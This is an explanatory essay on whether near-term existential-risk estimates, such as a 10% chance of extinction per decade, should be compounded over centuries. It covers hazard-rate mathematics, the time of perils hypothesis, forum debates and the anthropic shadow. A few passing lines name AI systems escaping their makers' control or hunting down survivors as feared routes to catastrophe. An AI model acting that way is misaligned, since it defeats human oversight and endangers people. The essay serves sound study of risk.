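# Existential risk over the next one to two centuries: should near-term estimates be extended to the long run?

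## What it means to estimate existential risk over one or two centuries

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills every human being or permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. Existential risk is the risk of such an event. Philosophers, forecasters, economists and computer scientists have tried to estimate this risk over different periods. Some estimates cover the next ten years, some the period up to 2100, and a few the next thousand years. Much of the disagreement over humanity's prospects concerns how to extend the short-term estimates to longer periods.

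In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If humanity faced a 10% risk in each decade it reached, its chance of surviving a century would be 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The total risk would pass 50% after about 66 years and reach about 65% after one century and 88% after two.

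Yet many people who give alarming figures for the near term also talk about a long future. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls humanity's odds good and expects a far better world after the danger has passed. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the risk for this century at one in six, told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity might last for hundreds of millions of years. Each man's views are consistent if the danger is temporary. Whether it is temporary is an empirical question that can't be settled by multiplying near-term estimates.

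### The terms

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of existential risks as threats that could cause human extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth. His later wording, which the philosopher David Thorstad adopts in *High risk, low reward* (2023), requires the loss of potential to be both permanent and drastic. A war that killed 99% of humanity would therefore not count if the survivors rebuilt, even if rebuilding took centuries.

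Extinction risk is narrower than existential risk because it covers only the cases in which no humans survive. Ord described to Fitch two existential catastrophes that would leave people alive: a collapse so complete that the survivors could never be more than foragers, and a "world in chains" under a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever overthrow. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. A 10% chance of extinction is a stronger claim than a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, since the wider category also includes catastrophes that people survive.

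A hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given period, provided that none has happened before it. The chance that a woman of eighty dies before she turns eighty-one is a hazard rate, because it applies only to women who reach eighty. Cumulative risk is the chance that the event happens at any time between now and a stated date, like a driver's chance of having at least one crash in forty years on the road. If the hazard rate is *h* in each of *n* periods, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A hazard rate of 10% per decade therefore gives a cumulative risk of 65% over ten decades, not 100%. The chance that the catastrophe happens in a particular decade falls from 10% for the first to 9% for the second and 8.1% for the third, because it may already have happened.

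The formula works only while *h* stays constant. Constant-hazard extrapolation, which applies the rate for one period to all later periods, therefore assumes that the rate will not change, and not all familiar cases of mortality support that assumption. The hazard rate for an adult human rises steeply with age. For species in nature it seems to be roughly constant, as Anders Sandberg (2017) notes in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, though some fossil data fit a slowly rising rate better. Sandberg applied several survivorship curves to humanity and concluded that nobody knows enough to draw up a sensible mortality table for it.

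Risks also differ by source. Natural risks include asteroids and supervolcanoes, while anthropogenic risks come from human activity, such as engineered pathogens or AI. Ord told Fitch that natural risks dominated for about 200,000 years, until the atomic bomb raised anthropogenic risk above the natural background.

The distinction between state risk and transition risk matters when extending an estimate forward in time. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. A family living on a flood plain faces this kind of risk, since every further year in the house adds to the chance of a flood. Transition risk comes from a one-off change. A surgery patient, for example, faces the danger of the operation once, and a slower surgeon does not necessarily make it greater. The distinction seems to go back to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *State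 vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a site for people who study how to do the most good. The entry's example of state risk is an asteroid strike, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. Its example of transition risk is the arrival of advanced AI.

Some anthropogenic risks are state risks, such as those from nuclear arsenals on alert or from many laboratories knowing how to build a dangerous pathogen. The same entry is therefore too quick to infer that most existential risk must be transition risk because most of it is anthropogenic and anthropogenic risks tend to come with transitions. Risk from AI may be a mixture of the two. The feared routes to catastrophe that Axios lists include a system escaping its makers' control and people using AI to design biological weapons. Humanity might face the danger of losing control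 only once, whereas the weapons would remain possible every year from then on.

In Sandberg's survival curves, a constant state risk lowers the chance of survival every year, while a transition risk lowers it once, after which the curve continues at its previous slope. If Hubinger's 10% were entirely transition risk, it should be counted only once, not again in each later decade. If it were entirely state risk, the 88% would follow, provided the state lasted throughout the period. An estimate for a single decade doesn't show how much of the risk is of each kind.

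### The time of perils hypothesis

The view that the danger is both unusual and temporary takes its name, the "time of perils", from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagined a sequence of events that might occur on many planets. Intelligence evolves, discovers that nature has laws, and uses them to build devices that can alter a world. Some civilisations then set limits on what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils"; the rest perish. He argued that humanity had entered this period because the same technology had given it, at the same time, the ability to wipe itself out and the ability to escape destruction by settling other worlds. Sagan concluded that humanity's short-term prospects were worse, and its long-term prospects better, than an estimate based only on its age would suggest.

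Sagan used "now" to mean a few centuries centred on the year in which the reader opens the book. The philosopher Derek Parfit worked on the same scale, in statements that MacAskill (2020) collects in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called the next few centuries the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that people live during "the hinge of history", and that if they act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period". The 2011 remark adds danger to importance. A century could be important without being dangerous, for instance if people made an irreversible choice of institutions that settled the whole future but threatened no one's survival. MacAskill also observes that Parfit never argued for the claim in his written work. In a talk at Oxford in 2015, Parfit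 gave one reason for it, that the period will be less critical once people have spread beyond the Earth.

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, split the hypothesis into two claims. The "elevated risk claim" is that extinction risk is higher now than at any earlier time in human history. The "future reduction of risk claim" is that it will fall drastically and permanently if civilisation lasts another few centuries. They write that hardly anyone disputes that risk has risen, although people disagree about when the rise began. The permanent fall is contested, and its supporters have often offered little more than vague appeals to growing wisdom. Jebari and Adler base their own argument for it on the emergence of world governance. If risk instead stayed at Ord's one in six per century, the cumulative risk over a thousand years would be 84%.

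The two claims are logically independent. Nuclear weapons alone make the first plausible, but they give no reason to expect the second. Jebari and Adler state both claims in terms of extinction, while Thorstad and others state the hypothesis in terms of existential risk as a whole. This broader version is harder to satisfy. For example, a world government that ended war between great powers would lower extinction risk, but it would still be an existential catastrophe if it turned into what Ord calls a "world in chains".

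Neither claim fixes a date. Thorstad makes this explicit by giving the hypothesis three adjustable quantities: the length of the perilous period in centuries, the hazard rate during it, and a much lower risk afterwards. Suppose two people accept a current hazard rate of 10% per decade and believe it will one day fall close to zero, but one expects the fall in twenty years and the other in two hundred. The cumulative risk over two centuries is then about 19% for the first and 88% for the second. Both accept the time of perils hypothesis, yet the second also thinks constant-hazard extrapolation is correct for the next two centuries. Carl Shulman, quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, thinks it quite likely that the catastrophe rate approaches zero "within a few centuries" if civilisation survives. On that forecast, the rate could still be high in 2150.

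### When the danger peaks

A person who says that the next one or two hundred years are not the most dangerous period may therefore hold any of several views. The table lists these alongside the two main views that person rejects.

| Position | Next decade or two | Rest of the next two centuries | Later centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak | High | Low | Low |
| Later peak | Lower than it will be | Rising | Highest |
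| Low throughout | Low | Low | Low |
| Peak over the next few centuries | High | High | Low |
| Persistent risk | High | High | High |

Someone who thinks that nearly all the danger lies in creating superhuman AI, and that this will happen soon and only once, would naturally expect risk to peak early. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares this step to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He uses the surgery comparison to argue about how soon people now alive should want the technology, but it also illustrates how the risk could be concentrated in one period, since a patient who survives the operation does not have to repeat it every ten years. On this view, the present century may still have a higher cumulative risk than any other because it contains the peak, but the danger will not continue through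 the century at the rate of its first decades.

Others suggest that the greatest risks may come later. Sagan listed the hazards known in 1994 and thought technologies then under development would probably add others, perhaps more serious. MacAskill points out that if extinction risk is high now but will be higher later, the later period might matter more than the present. *Human Extinction* (2025), a demographic paper, projects from falling birth rates that the last humans will die by 2394, well beyond the two-century period. Its method deserves some suspicion because it takes the recent five-year change in the ratio of small children to adults of childbearing age and extends it for 369 years. This is the same kind of extrapolation as extending a ten-year risk estimate over two centuries, and it needs the same justification.

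Claims that risk is low throughout also vary in strength. *Humanity will outlive climate change and nuclear war*, an essay in Quartz, calls apocalypse nearly impossible because humans, like ants, are too numerous and dispersed to die out, even if disasters kill a great many of them. This argument concerns extinction, so it doesn't apply to a permanent dictatorship. It also works better for bombs and droughts than for a pathogen that could spread to the survivors or an AI system that could seek them out. Fodor (2020) argues more narrowly that Ord greatly overestimates the risks from AI and engineered pandemics. Even if that is right, the remaining risk could still be worth worrying about. Axios reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers any figure for AI catastrophe a wild guess but thinks one much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. How reassuring that comparison is depends on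 how likely one thinks a nuclear holocaust is.

All these positions reject Parfit's view that the peak in risk is spread over the next few centuries. Ord shares Parfit's view. He told Fitch that the present era is the most dangerous humanity will ever encounter, and that "surviving the next few centuries" is the hardest step.

On the remaining view, risk is high and never comes down. The economist Tyler Cowen holds a version of it. He argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a low-probability event will happen given enough time, and he gave humanity 700 or 800 years at best. He later told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the number was half a joke, but he had said something similar in 2018, in Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, where his most likely scenario had people lasting for centuries but not for 50,000 years. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*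 (2026) goes further and attributes the risk to general intelligence itself. It argues that every major capability intelligence confers brings a matching danger, so a species that has it may be bound to undermine itself, but the only evidence for this comes from one species, which has not yet gone extinct.

Thorstad argues that the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will later fall, lacks good support. He concludes that if risk is as high as the pessimists believe and does not later fall, humanity has little future to protect, but he does not predict that risk will stay high. A reader who finds that consequence absurd can reject the high estimate of present risk instead.

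Risk could persist at a rate well below 10% per decade. If Cowen's roughly 750 years were humanity's average remaining lifetime under a constant hazard rate, the risk would be a little over 1% per decade and about 23% over two centuries. The 88% figure assumes both a very high starting rate and no decline, and people who accept one of these assumptions often reject the other.

### "Alarmism" and "optimism"

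The labels "alarmist" and "optimist" make these positions harder to tell apart. To call an estimate alarmist is to say that it is too high, which is the point in dispute. People who make this charge often cite the long record of failed prophecies. Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* discusses that argument and the reply that present-day arguments are better than the old ones. "Optimism" is ambiguous because it can mean believing either that humanity will probably survive or that life will be splendid if it does. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that he was "really optimistic" about the future people could have if they survive the risks, which is compatible with any chance of survival above zero.

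Both words also leave out the time period. Amodei rejects "doomerism", which he defines as treating doom as inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, but in the same essay he writes that the world is considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than it was in 2023. He is alarmed about the next few years and hopeful about what follows. Cowen expects living standards to keep rising for the foreseeable future, but he also expects the species to be gone within a millennium. His 750 years would imply a risk of about one in eight for the coming century, not far from Ord's one in six. Cowen and Ord are measuring slightly different things, and Cowen was half joking, but they could agree almost exactly about the next hundred years and still disagree completely about the next thousand.

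## The mathematical case against extending near-term risk to later centuries

A more general formula than 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ lets the hazard rate change. Divide the future into short intervals of length Δ. If the hazard rate at time *s* is *h*(*s*), humanity's chance of getting through the interval that starts then is about 1 − *h*(*s*)Δ, which for a small Δ is almost the same as exp(−*h*(*s*)Δ). To survive the whole period humanity has to get through every interval in turn, so the separate chances multiply. Multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents, and as the intervals shrink the sum becomes an integral:

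S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

S(t) is the chance that no catastrophe has happened by time *t*. The integral is the total hazard, or the area under the hazard curve, and it can exceed one because it is not a probability. If the total hazard is *H*, the cumulative risk is 1 − exp(−*H*). A 10% risk in one decade corresponds to a total hazard of about 0.105. Twenty such decades give a total hazard of 2.1, so constant-hazard extrapolation produces a two-century risk of 1 − exp(−2.1), or about 88%.

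### When humanity could survive for ever

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this formula to work out when a civilisation has any chance of avoiding a man-made catastrophe for ever. The total hazard *H* over all future time must be finite, because exp(−*H*) is zero if *H* is infinite. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) explains that in medical statistics, a total hazard that levels off leaves a "cure fraction", the share of cases in which the event never happens.

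Over an endless future, the total hazard grows without limit if the hazard rate is constant, however small, but stays finite if the rate falls fast enough. *Survival Strategies* (2008) considers a risk that shrinks by a fixed proportion every year. If each year's hazard is 60% of the year before, the total hazard over all future years equals that of two and a half years at the starting rate.

Even if the hazard keeps falling, the chance of surviving for ever can be zero. Suppose the total hazard is 0.1 in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The chance of survival is about 75% after ten centuries, 47% after a thousand and 24% after a million, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the hazard instead falls with the square of the century's number (to a quarter of its initial value in the second century and a ninth in the third), the chance of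 surviving for ever is about 85%. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, a hazard that falls in proportion to 1/*t* falls too slowly to leave any chance of surviving for ever, but any higher power of *t* is enough.

The condition matters very little for the next two hundred years, although it matters a great deal for claims about millions of years. A permanent risk of 0.1% per century would bring eventual catastrophe with probability one, yet humanity would have a 99.8% chance of surviving the next two centuries. That chance depends only on the area under the first two hundred years of the risk curve, which may be smaller than a near-term estimate suggests for several reasons.

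### Dangers that come only once

A transition risk adds a fixed amount to the total hazard and then stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, models AI risk as a mixture of state hazard, which comes from keeping systems of a given capability, and step hazard, which comes from rapid jumps in capability. In its baseline case, development without restraint carries a 75% chance of catastrophe during the AI takeoff. That is a total hazard of about 1.39, split equally between the two sources, with three quarters of the total falling in the last three months. Extending the rate from those months makes no sense, because the burst of change that produces it ends. Over a full year, that rate would leave a survival chance of under 2%.

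These numbers are modeling assumptions, not measurements, but the model's structure is still useful because it separates step hazard from state hazard. During a pause in development, the step hazard stops. The state hazard continues while capability stays fixed, and it declines only as safety knowledge grows.

A danger that comes only once may be followed by others. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers *N* independent threats about which nothing is known, and treats every survival probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each. The average chance of surviving one threat is then a half, and the chance of surviving them all is 2⁻ᴺ, or one in eight for three threats and less than one in a thousand for ten. The uniform distribution is an arbitrary and pessimistic assumption, but the survival probabilities of independent threats multiply whatever their values. If dangerous transitions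 keep arriving at a steady pace, as they might in Bostrom's model of invention as drawing balls from an urn, the risk per century stays level even though nobody faces the same transition twice. Counting AI risk only once is therefore reasonable for AI, but it doesn't settle how much risk later transitions will bring.

### What survival would reveal about the hazard

Forecasts of existential risk can fall over time even if the true risk per century is constant, as long as its size is uncertain. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 40% or 0.1% per century. The forecast for the coming century is the average, 20%. Humanity would have a 60% chance of surviving that century under the higher rate and a 99.9% chance under the lower one. If it survives, Bayes' rule therefore reduces the probability of the 40% rate from 50% to 38%, and the forecast for the second century is 15%. After ten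 centuries of survival, the probability of the 40% rate is about 0.6%, and the forecast for the next century is about 0.34%.

The chance of surviving those ten centuries is the average of 0.6% and 99%, or about 50%. If the risk were a constant 20% per century, the chance would be 11%. A forecaster who compounds the average rate in effect ignores the possibility that the rate was low all along.

When the rate is constant but unknown, compounding its average always overstates the cumulative risk over more than one period. The size of the error depends on how widely the possible rates vary and how quickly evidence about them arrives. With equal odds of 19% and 21% per century, the error is negligible. In the 40% and 0.1% example, the cumulative risk over two centuries is 32% instead of 36%. But a 10% forecast for the next decade might reflect even odds that the risk is 20% per decade or practically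 nil. The cumulative risk is then about 45% over one century and 49% over two, whereas compounding 10% per decade gives 65% and 88%.

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last longer still. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that it arises naturally with constant and even rising hazard rates, not only with falling ones as people often assume, so long as there is a probability distribution over the size of the rate. In one of his examples, an atom of a radioactive isotope with an unknown half-life does not become more stable with age, but the longer it goes without decaying, the more likely it is to have a long half-life. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that a known constant rate is the only case in which the time already survived makes no difference to the chance of surviving longer.

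In this example, survival changes the forecast but not the underlying risk. If the true rate is 40% per century, humanity almost certainly perishes within the ten centuries, and no one is left to revise the forecast. The inference is also only as reliable as the assumption that past and future dangers have something in common. For example, a century without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the danger from a weapon invented at the end of it.

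### A hazard rate that falls

The hazard itself may also decline. Suppose the risk is 10% in each of the next two decades and then halves every decade. The cumulative risk over the century is about 27%, of which 19 percentage points fall in the first twenty years. If humanity survives that century, the risk in the following one is about 0.04%. A forecaster who assumes a constant risk of 10% per decade would give the same estimate for the next twenty years.

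If the hazard falls slowly, much of the high cumulative risk remains. If it halves every fifty years instead of every ten, the cumulative risk is 49% over one century and 57% over two, and the second century still carries a risk of about 15% if humanity survives the first.

### Why the hazard need not fall

The survival formula works equally well whether the hazard rises or falls. In the simplest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If technology stops advancing, the hazard rate stays constant and catastrophe is eventually unavoidable. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe. If technology keeps advancing, the simple model gives no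 reason to think that later levels are safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this, so they go on to models in which greater wealth pays for more safety.

Improving safety may not be enough either. In one of their examples, policies and tools reduce the danger of any given technology in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)², while the technology itself becomes more dangerous in proportion to (1 + *t*)ᵏ. The hazard is the product of the two. With the same improvement in safety, the total hazard over all time is finite if *k* is 0.5, so humanity may survive for ever, but infinite if *k* is 1.5.

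New technology can raise the hazard simply by spreading. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which a certain number of actors each have a small yearly chance of using a technology that would end it. If the civilisation has an even chance of lasting 600 years with a fixed number of actors, 1% annual growth in that number cuts the period to about 190 years. The growth raises the risk in the first decade only from 1.1% to about 1.2%, but it raises the risk over two centuries from 21% to about 52%. In this case, a forecaster who measured the first decade's risk perfectly and extended it would badly underestimate the long-run risk.

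*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world where transformative AI runs the economy, nobody mitigates the risk, and the hazard rises with consumption. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth in consumption makes it rise linearly over time. In another, the hazard approaches a ceiling, so in the long run this version behaves like the constant-hazard case.

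Extending a low estimate for the coming decade to later centuries therefore requires as much justification as extending a high one. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of a rule for forecasting how long things will last from their age alone, uses the human lifespan to illustrate the trouble with long-range prediction. A long period with a low death rate is followed by relatively rapid extinction. The death rate at age ten is thus a poor basis for estimating a child's chance of reaching 150.

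The following calculations all start from a 10% risk in the next decade.

| Course of the hazard | Risk over one century | Risk over two centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 10% per decade | 65% | 88% |
| A single transition, no other risk | 10% | 10% |
| Even odds of 20% per decade or none | 45% | 49% |
| 10% for two decades, then halving each decade | 27% | 27% |
| Rising by one percentage point each decade | 79% | 99% |

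A ten-year estimate is compatible with every row, so choosing between the rows requires evidence about weapons, institutions and AI systems. People who disagree about risk in the second century usually disagree about these subjects.

### Is constant risk a fair default?

Some of the most thorough debate about what to assume without such evidence took place on the EA Forum. Thorstad (2022) posted *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* there, an early version of his argument that high risk makes efforts to reduce it less valuable. In his starting model, risk is the same in every century, and he set it at about 20%. To support that figure, he cited Ord's estimate of one in six and a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference, where participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%.

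A reader objected that these estimates cover only this century, and doubted that the people who made them expect a similar risk in every later century. Another reader cited Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* of a 50% chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe. If the risk this century is one in six, that estimate implies a total risk of about 40% over all later centuries, provided humanity survives this one. A one-in-six risk in every later century would exceed 40% within three centuries.

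Thorstad accepted that many people with high estimates for this century believe in a time of perils, and said one lesson of his paper is that they probably should. He had first defined pessimism as a claim about the present century, but then he had to keep repeating the assumption of constant risk, and readers complained about that too. The objection is right that Ord's estimate gives no support for a rate of one in six in the 2200s. But it weakens Thorstad's argument less, because that argument concerns what follows if a high rate persists.

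Other readers thought a constant rate was an odd assumption. One argued that it should be harder to kill 10²⁰ people than 10¹⁰. If groups of people live or die independently, each extra group lowers the chance that all of them die. *Survival Strategies* does a similar calculation for computer files. If someone stores data on a drive with a 50% chance of failing each year and adds an independent copy every year, the data have a 29% chance of lasting forever. Both results depend on independence, though. The same reader conceded that if any one person who wants to destroy the world can do so, a larger population means more danger.

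Thorstad replied that he would welcome explicit models of how the risk falls. He suggested that in most models, humanity avoids eventual extinction only if risk keeps falling exponentially or faster, and at a rapid enough rate. This overstates the requirement, since the inverse-square decline described earlier is slower than exponential and still leaves a good chance of surviving forever. But he was right to ask what would cause such a decline and keep it going.

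Another commenter used basketball to explain why the risks in different centuries are not independent. If a forecaster expects a team to win 30% of its games and it wins more than half, the team was probably better than expected rather than repeatedly lucky. By the commenter's count, three of the thirty NBA teams that year won a number of games that a simple calculation, treating games as independent, put at less than one in a thousand. Shulman drew out what this implies for the long run. He thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching some stable, safe condition, and argued that Thorstad's conclusion requires more than 99% confidence that it will not. He cited the economist Martin Weitzman's result that over long periods the lowest plausible discount rate dominates the average, because values discounted at higher rates shrink toward zero.

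These replies show that assuming a constant rate is convenient but not neutral. Someone with substantial doubt about the size of the hazard, and no opinion about whether it will change, should already expect a lower figure for later centuries. Doubt about whether new technologies will raise the hazard is a reason to expect a higher one, and the basketball argument does not remove that doubt.

The commenters also argued over whether a fall in risk would be surprising. Thorstad described the time of perils hypothesis as the claim that risk has recently risen, is still growing, will soon drop to an almost unnoticeable level and will then stay there forever. He wrote that few quantities in nature behave like this, and that before hearing any argument a person might give the hypothesis less than one chance in a million, or even in a billion, of being true.

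One critic replied that every alternative is surprising too. If risk is high now, either it has always been high, which fits badly with humanity's long survival, or it was low and has jumped. After a jump, risk can stay high or fall, and the critic saw no reason to think it much more likely to stay high. Personal dangers usually pass, as when a gunman misses or an infection clears. Hardly anyone faces a one-in-four chance of death in each of many successive periods.

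A third participant answered that risk could follow many other paths, including steady trends, oscillations and random walks, and that on several of these it would tend to persist. For example, if large changes are rare, the present level will probably continue for some time. The critic admitted that overlooking oscillation was "a pretty large mistake" and conceded that general considerations might justify 90% or even 99.9% confidence against the hypothesis, but not the extreme odds. Both thought that a serious answer would have to look at particular technologies.

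Much of the improbability Thorstad found comes from the requirement that risk stay low "for ever". If the hazard dropped in 2050 and rose sharply in 2600, the hypothesis as he stated it would be false, but the next two centuries as a whole would still be much safer than a constant rate implies.

The same disagreement came up again under an EA Forum post, *Summary*, which summarises Thorstad's later paper *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*. The paper criticises calculations that treat a small cut in cumulative risk as a modest achievement. If the risk per century were constant, it would have to be of the order of one in a million for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years.

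A commenter replied that the century may be the wrong unit, and compared humanity to people on a boat who have to put up a sail once. They have a 50% chance of falling in when they try and are in almost no danger otherwise, but nobody knows when they will try. The commenter estimated the timing with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has not yet happened from the number of opportunities it has had. After one century without an attempt, the chance of one in the next century is a third. That chance falls to a quarter after two centuries without an attempt, and to a fifth after three.

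The risk of falling in is therefore about 17% in the next century. For a crew still aboard, it drops to 10% in the century after, about 7% in the one after that, and around 0.02% a hundred centuries from now. The cumulative risk is 25% after two centuries, compared with 31% if the risk per century stayed constant, and it never exceeds 50%. Risk per century declines smoothly even though the danger of the manoeuvre never changes, and no one could ever announce that the period of high risk had ended.

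A sceptic in the thread found the metaphor more confusing than helpful. Nuclear weapons also arrived through a transition, but the danger remained and now rises and falls with international politics. Future inventions could also create lasting danger. The sceptic added that a gradual fall in state risk would produce the same curve without any sail. The commenter agreed that the example framed the discussion but wasn't evidence that risk will drop, and that nuclear risk is better understood as a state risk. They also discussed a world that settles at a state risk of about 1%. At 1% per century, humanity would have almost no chance of surviving for millions of years, but a 98% chance of surviving any given two centuries.

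## What humanity's survival so far shows about future risk

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the species had faced a 1% risk of extinction in each century, its chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. The average risk must therefore have been well below 1% per century. In almost all of those centuries the risk came from nature, so this record is good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes but very poor evidence about nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than one century.

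### The upper bound on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) did this calculation in detail in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assumed a constant rate of extinction risk from natural causes and compared how likely humanity would be to survive 200,000 years at different rates.

Their baseline was a rate of one in 100 million a year, at which such a record is almost certain. At one in 87,000 a year the record is about a tenth as likely as at the baseline, and at one in 14,000 a year it is about a millionth as likely. They concluded that the true rate is probably below the first of these figures and almost certainly below the second. Per century, the two bounds are about 0.12% and 0.7%. Older starting points for the record give tighter bounds:

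| Start of the record | Length in years | Risk per century probably below | Almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 0.12% | 0.69% |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 0.07% | 0.44% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.04% | 0.24% |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 0.01% | 0.07% |

The last row is the least secure, since several species of *Homo* died out while the genus survived.

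If the rate varied, the same figures limit its average. A short period of high risk barely changes an average over 2,000 centuries, so the record can't rule out such a period, even in the distant past. For example, two centuries with a 10% risk each would add about 0.2 to the total hazard, and the 0.12% bound allows a total of 2.3.

As a check, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. The highest mammal extinction rate they cite is about 0.02% per century. The median hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years.

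By one estimate, supervolcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material occur every 17,000 years, a rate nearly as high as the loosest upper bound on the rate of human extinction. But at that rate, humanity has already survived about a dozen of them. The largest eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and human communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

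In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) apply Laplace's rule of succession to only the last 10,000 years and get a looser limit of about 1% per century. Applied to humanity's full 2,000 centuries, the rule gives about 0.05%. The shorter record is more relevant to a permanent collapse of civilisation, because civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. The survival of Ice Age foragers doesn't show how a world of cities and global trade would cope with a supervolcano.

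The bounds also cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and modern conditions could make some natural hazards worse. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a nuclear power might mistake a small asteroid impact for an attack. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report that the risk researcher Seth Baum similarly thinks the bounds neglect the fragility of modern civilisation. Still, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would have to multiply the natural danger by at least 14, and by 870 on the tightest bound, for a natural disease to pose a yearly extinction risk of one in 1,000.

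Technology has also made some natural risks easier to rule out. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and the review puts the chance that an asteroid that large will hit Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000.

### The anthropic shadow

However common extinctions are, people can never find one in their own species' past, because no one would be left to look. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the title phrase for the catastrophes hidden in this way, and argue that this makes risk estimates based on the historical record too low.

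Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 would have no eruption, 45 would have one that kills everyone, and 5 would have one that people survive. People would remain in 55 worlds, and only 5 of those, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times this frequency. The gap widens as the event becomes deadlier, and they conclude that history gives no reliable estimate for events that would certainly kill everyone.

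Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their bounds. Humans may have needed a very long time to develop language, writing and science. If so, anyone able to date fossils would find a long history behind them, whatever the extinction rate. They modelled the arrival of such observers in four ways: a single chance event, an event that becomes more likely over time, a series of chance events, and a fixed wait.

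The bounds change little in the first model. Even if observers would typically take billions of years to appear, the 0.12% bound rises only to 0.19% per century, and the 0.69% bound to 0.83%. This is because, if extinction were frequent, only species that developed science unusually fast would develop it at all, and they would look back on a short past. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science after a million. The few species that develop science would typically have existed for about 1,000 years when they did, whereas humans have existed for 200,000.

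The result is very different if science always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop. Every species that develops it then finds at least that much history behind it, so the length of the record is no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this model implausible because it rules out science developing earlier. At a risk of 1% per century, humanity's survival so far would be the two-in-a-billion fluke calculated above, and anyone who accepts a fluke of that size should also allow some small chance that science could have come much sooner. The researchers point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe.

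Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that there is no bias to correct. Suppose the eruption example runs for 20 successive periods. If each period has a 50% chance of an eruption, any survivors will tend to find eruptions in about one period in eleven, but the chance that anyone survives all 20 periods is about six in a million. If the chance of an eruption is really one in eleven, the chance that anyone survives is about 18%. Long survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate, which cancels the supposed underestimate. Given a long enough record, survivors who find eruptions in one period in eleven should conclude that the true rate is about one in eleven.

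Thomas also imagines a Martian studying the same geological record. The Martian would exist whatever happened on Earth, so its evidence would have no survivorship bias, and a long human history would be good evidence that extinction is rare on Earth. A human studying the record has the same evidence, except that they also know they are the human and not the Martian, which is irrelevant to the risk from volcanoes.

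On this view, the correction in the 2019 paper assumes that humanity survived long enough to produce observers, but that survival is itself evidence of low risk. Including this evidence in the calculation restores the original bounds, even if observers can appear only after a fixed time.

The argument depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, a question philosophers also dispute when they debate the doomsday argument. Thomas accepts that this step will be controversial. A 2022 forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had already defended the ordinary way of estimating catastrophic risk, though its author worried about having missed something because so many smart people accept the anthropic shadow.

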